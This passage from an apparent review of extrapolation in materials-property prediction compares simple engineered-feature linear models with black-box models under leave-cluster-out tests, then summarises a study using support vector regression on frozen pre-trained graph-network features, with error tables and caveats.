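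Muckley and colleagues simulated extrapolation by leaving out clusters, a method that Meredig and colleagues (2018) had introduced for materials. An algorithm sorts the data into 3 to 10 clusters of similar inputs, and each cluster goes entirely into the training, validation or test set. They divided each dataset this way ten times, and divided it randomly another ten times to measure interpolation.

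Each linear model had the form y = az + b, where z was a single engineered feature. To find z, a program raised the inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times and kept the product that correlated best with the output in the validation set. This is a very restricted form of symbolic regression. The linear models were compared with a random forest and an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, both of which received all the original inputs.

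The table gives the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the test outputs, so a model that always predicts the mean scores 1.

| Test | Linear model, median error | Black-box models, median error | Comparisons won by the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test points | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Left-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | About 40% |

The linear models' error was twice that of the black-box models inside the training clusters, but only 5% larger outside them. The gap narrowed because the black-box models got much worse. Neither kind of model did well outside the clusters, where the linear models' error of 0.81 and the black-box models' error of 0.77 correspond to R² values of 0.34 and 0.41. Part of the increase in error may come from the measure, since outputs usually vary less within one cluster than across the whole dataset.

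The comparison also favoured the linear models in two ways. Muckley and colleagues chose the linear models' feature using labelled data from the validation clusters, which lay outside the training clusters, and the black-box models did not use these data. They also left the black-box models at their default settings because tuning inside the training range can harm extrapolation, but the defaults probably left the MLP undertrained on the smallest datasets. By default, the software trains on up to 200 rows at a time and makes at most 200 passes through the data. The fish dataset has only 158 fish in total, so each pass was a single batch and the MLP could make at most 200 weight updates.

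On fish weight and heat capacity, the linear models almost always won outside the training clusters. The best feature for fish weight combined the square of one length with the width and the ratio of the height to another length. This is close to length times width times height. A formula based on volume should still work for large fish when fitted to small ones, but a random forest can't predict a weight above that of the heaviest fish in its training data.

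The feature for the heat capacity of molecules was the square root of the vibrational energy divided by the cube root of a rotational constant. It explained 87% of the variation and used plausible quantities, but it is not a known law. In many datasets the same input appeared among the best features with several different exponents, so the data didn't settle the form of the relationship. A linear model of this kind can match a random forest outside the training data simply because its linear form limits the kinds of error it can make.

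Leaving out a cluster doesn't guarantee extrapolation either. The algorithm divides the data into clusters even when the data form one continuous cloud, so a left-out cluster may lie between others. In a similar test by Yu and colleagues, the average errors on left-out clusters were 0.408 for refractive index and 0.089 for stiffness under shear, compared with 0.429 and 0.089 on ordinary test points.

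### Simple regression on features from a pre-trained network

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, fed internal features from three large graph networks into a simple final model, support vector regression (SVR). They kept the weights of the networks, which had been trained on molecules attached to surfaces, fixed. They compared this approach with CGCNN, a graph network that they trained further on the same task. Their data were 9,024 layered crystals, each with foreign atoms between the layers of a host material. They tested predictions for new structures and for extreme outputs separately.

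| RMSE of formation energy (electronvolts per atom) | SVR on pre-trained features | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Host materials not in training | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| Both | 0.199 | 0.308 |

New hosts raised the errors less than extreme energies did. In a further test on alloys, the training data came from the 2018 release of the Materials Project and the test data from the 2021 release. For alloys with energies above the highest training value of 1.575, the error was 0.881 for SVR and 2.778 for the graph network. But the network was also weak inside the training range, where its error was more than twice SVR's, and in an earlier study XGBoost had a lower overall error than the network on the same data (0.537 against 0.876).

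These alloys have energies outside the training range, but their features may still be close to those in the training data. That may be why an SVR with bump-shaped kernels succeeded here, even though its predictions return to a constant far from its training points. The features mattered more than the regression method. SVR on a standard set of hand-designed descriptors had an error of 2.262. Ridge regression, a linear method, did only slightly worse than SVR when both used the pre-trained features.

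The largest errors on new hosts were for yttrium oxide and graphite. Few of the layered crystals contained yttrium, although the element was in the pre-training data. Predictions for lithium, which was absent from pre-training but common among the layered crystals, were good. Carbon was common in both datasets, so graphite would have seemed familiar judging by the labels. But graphite was the only electrically neutral host in the data, with electrons that spread across its layers, and other carbon compounds gave the model little information about it.
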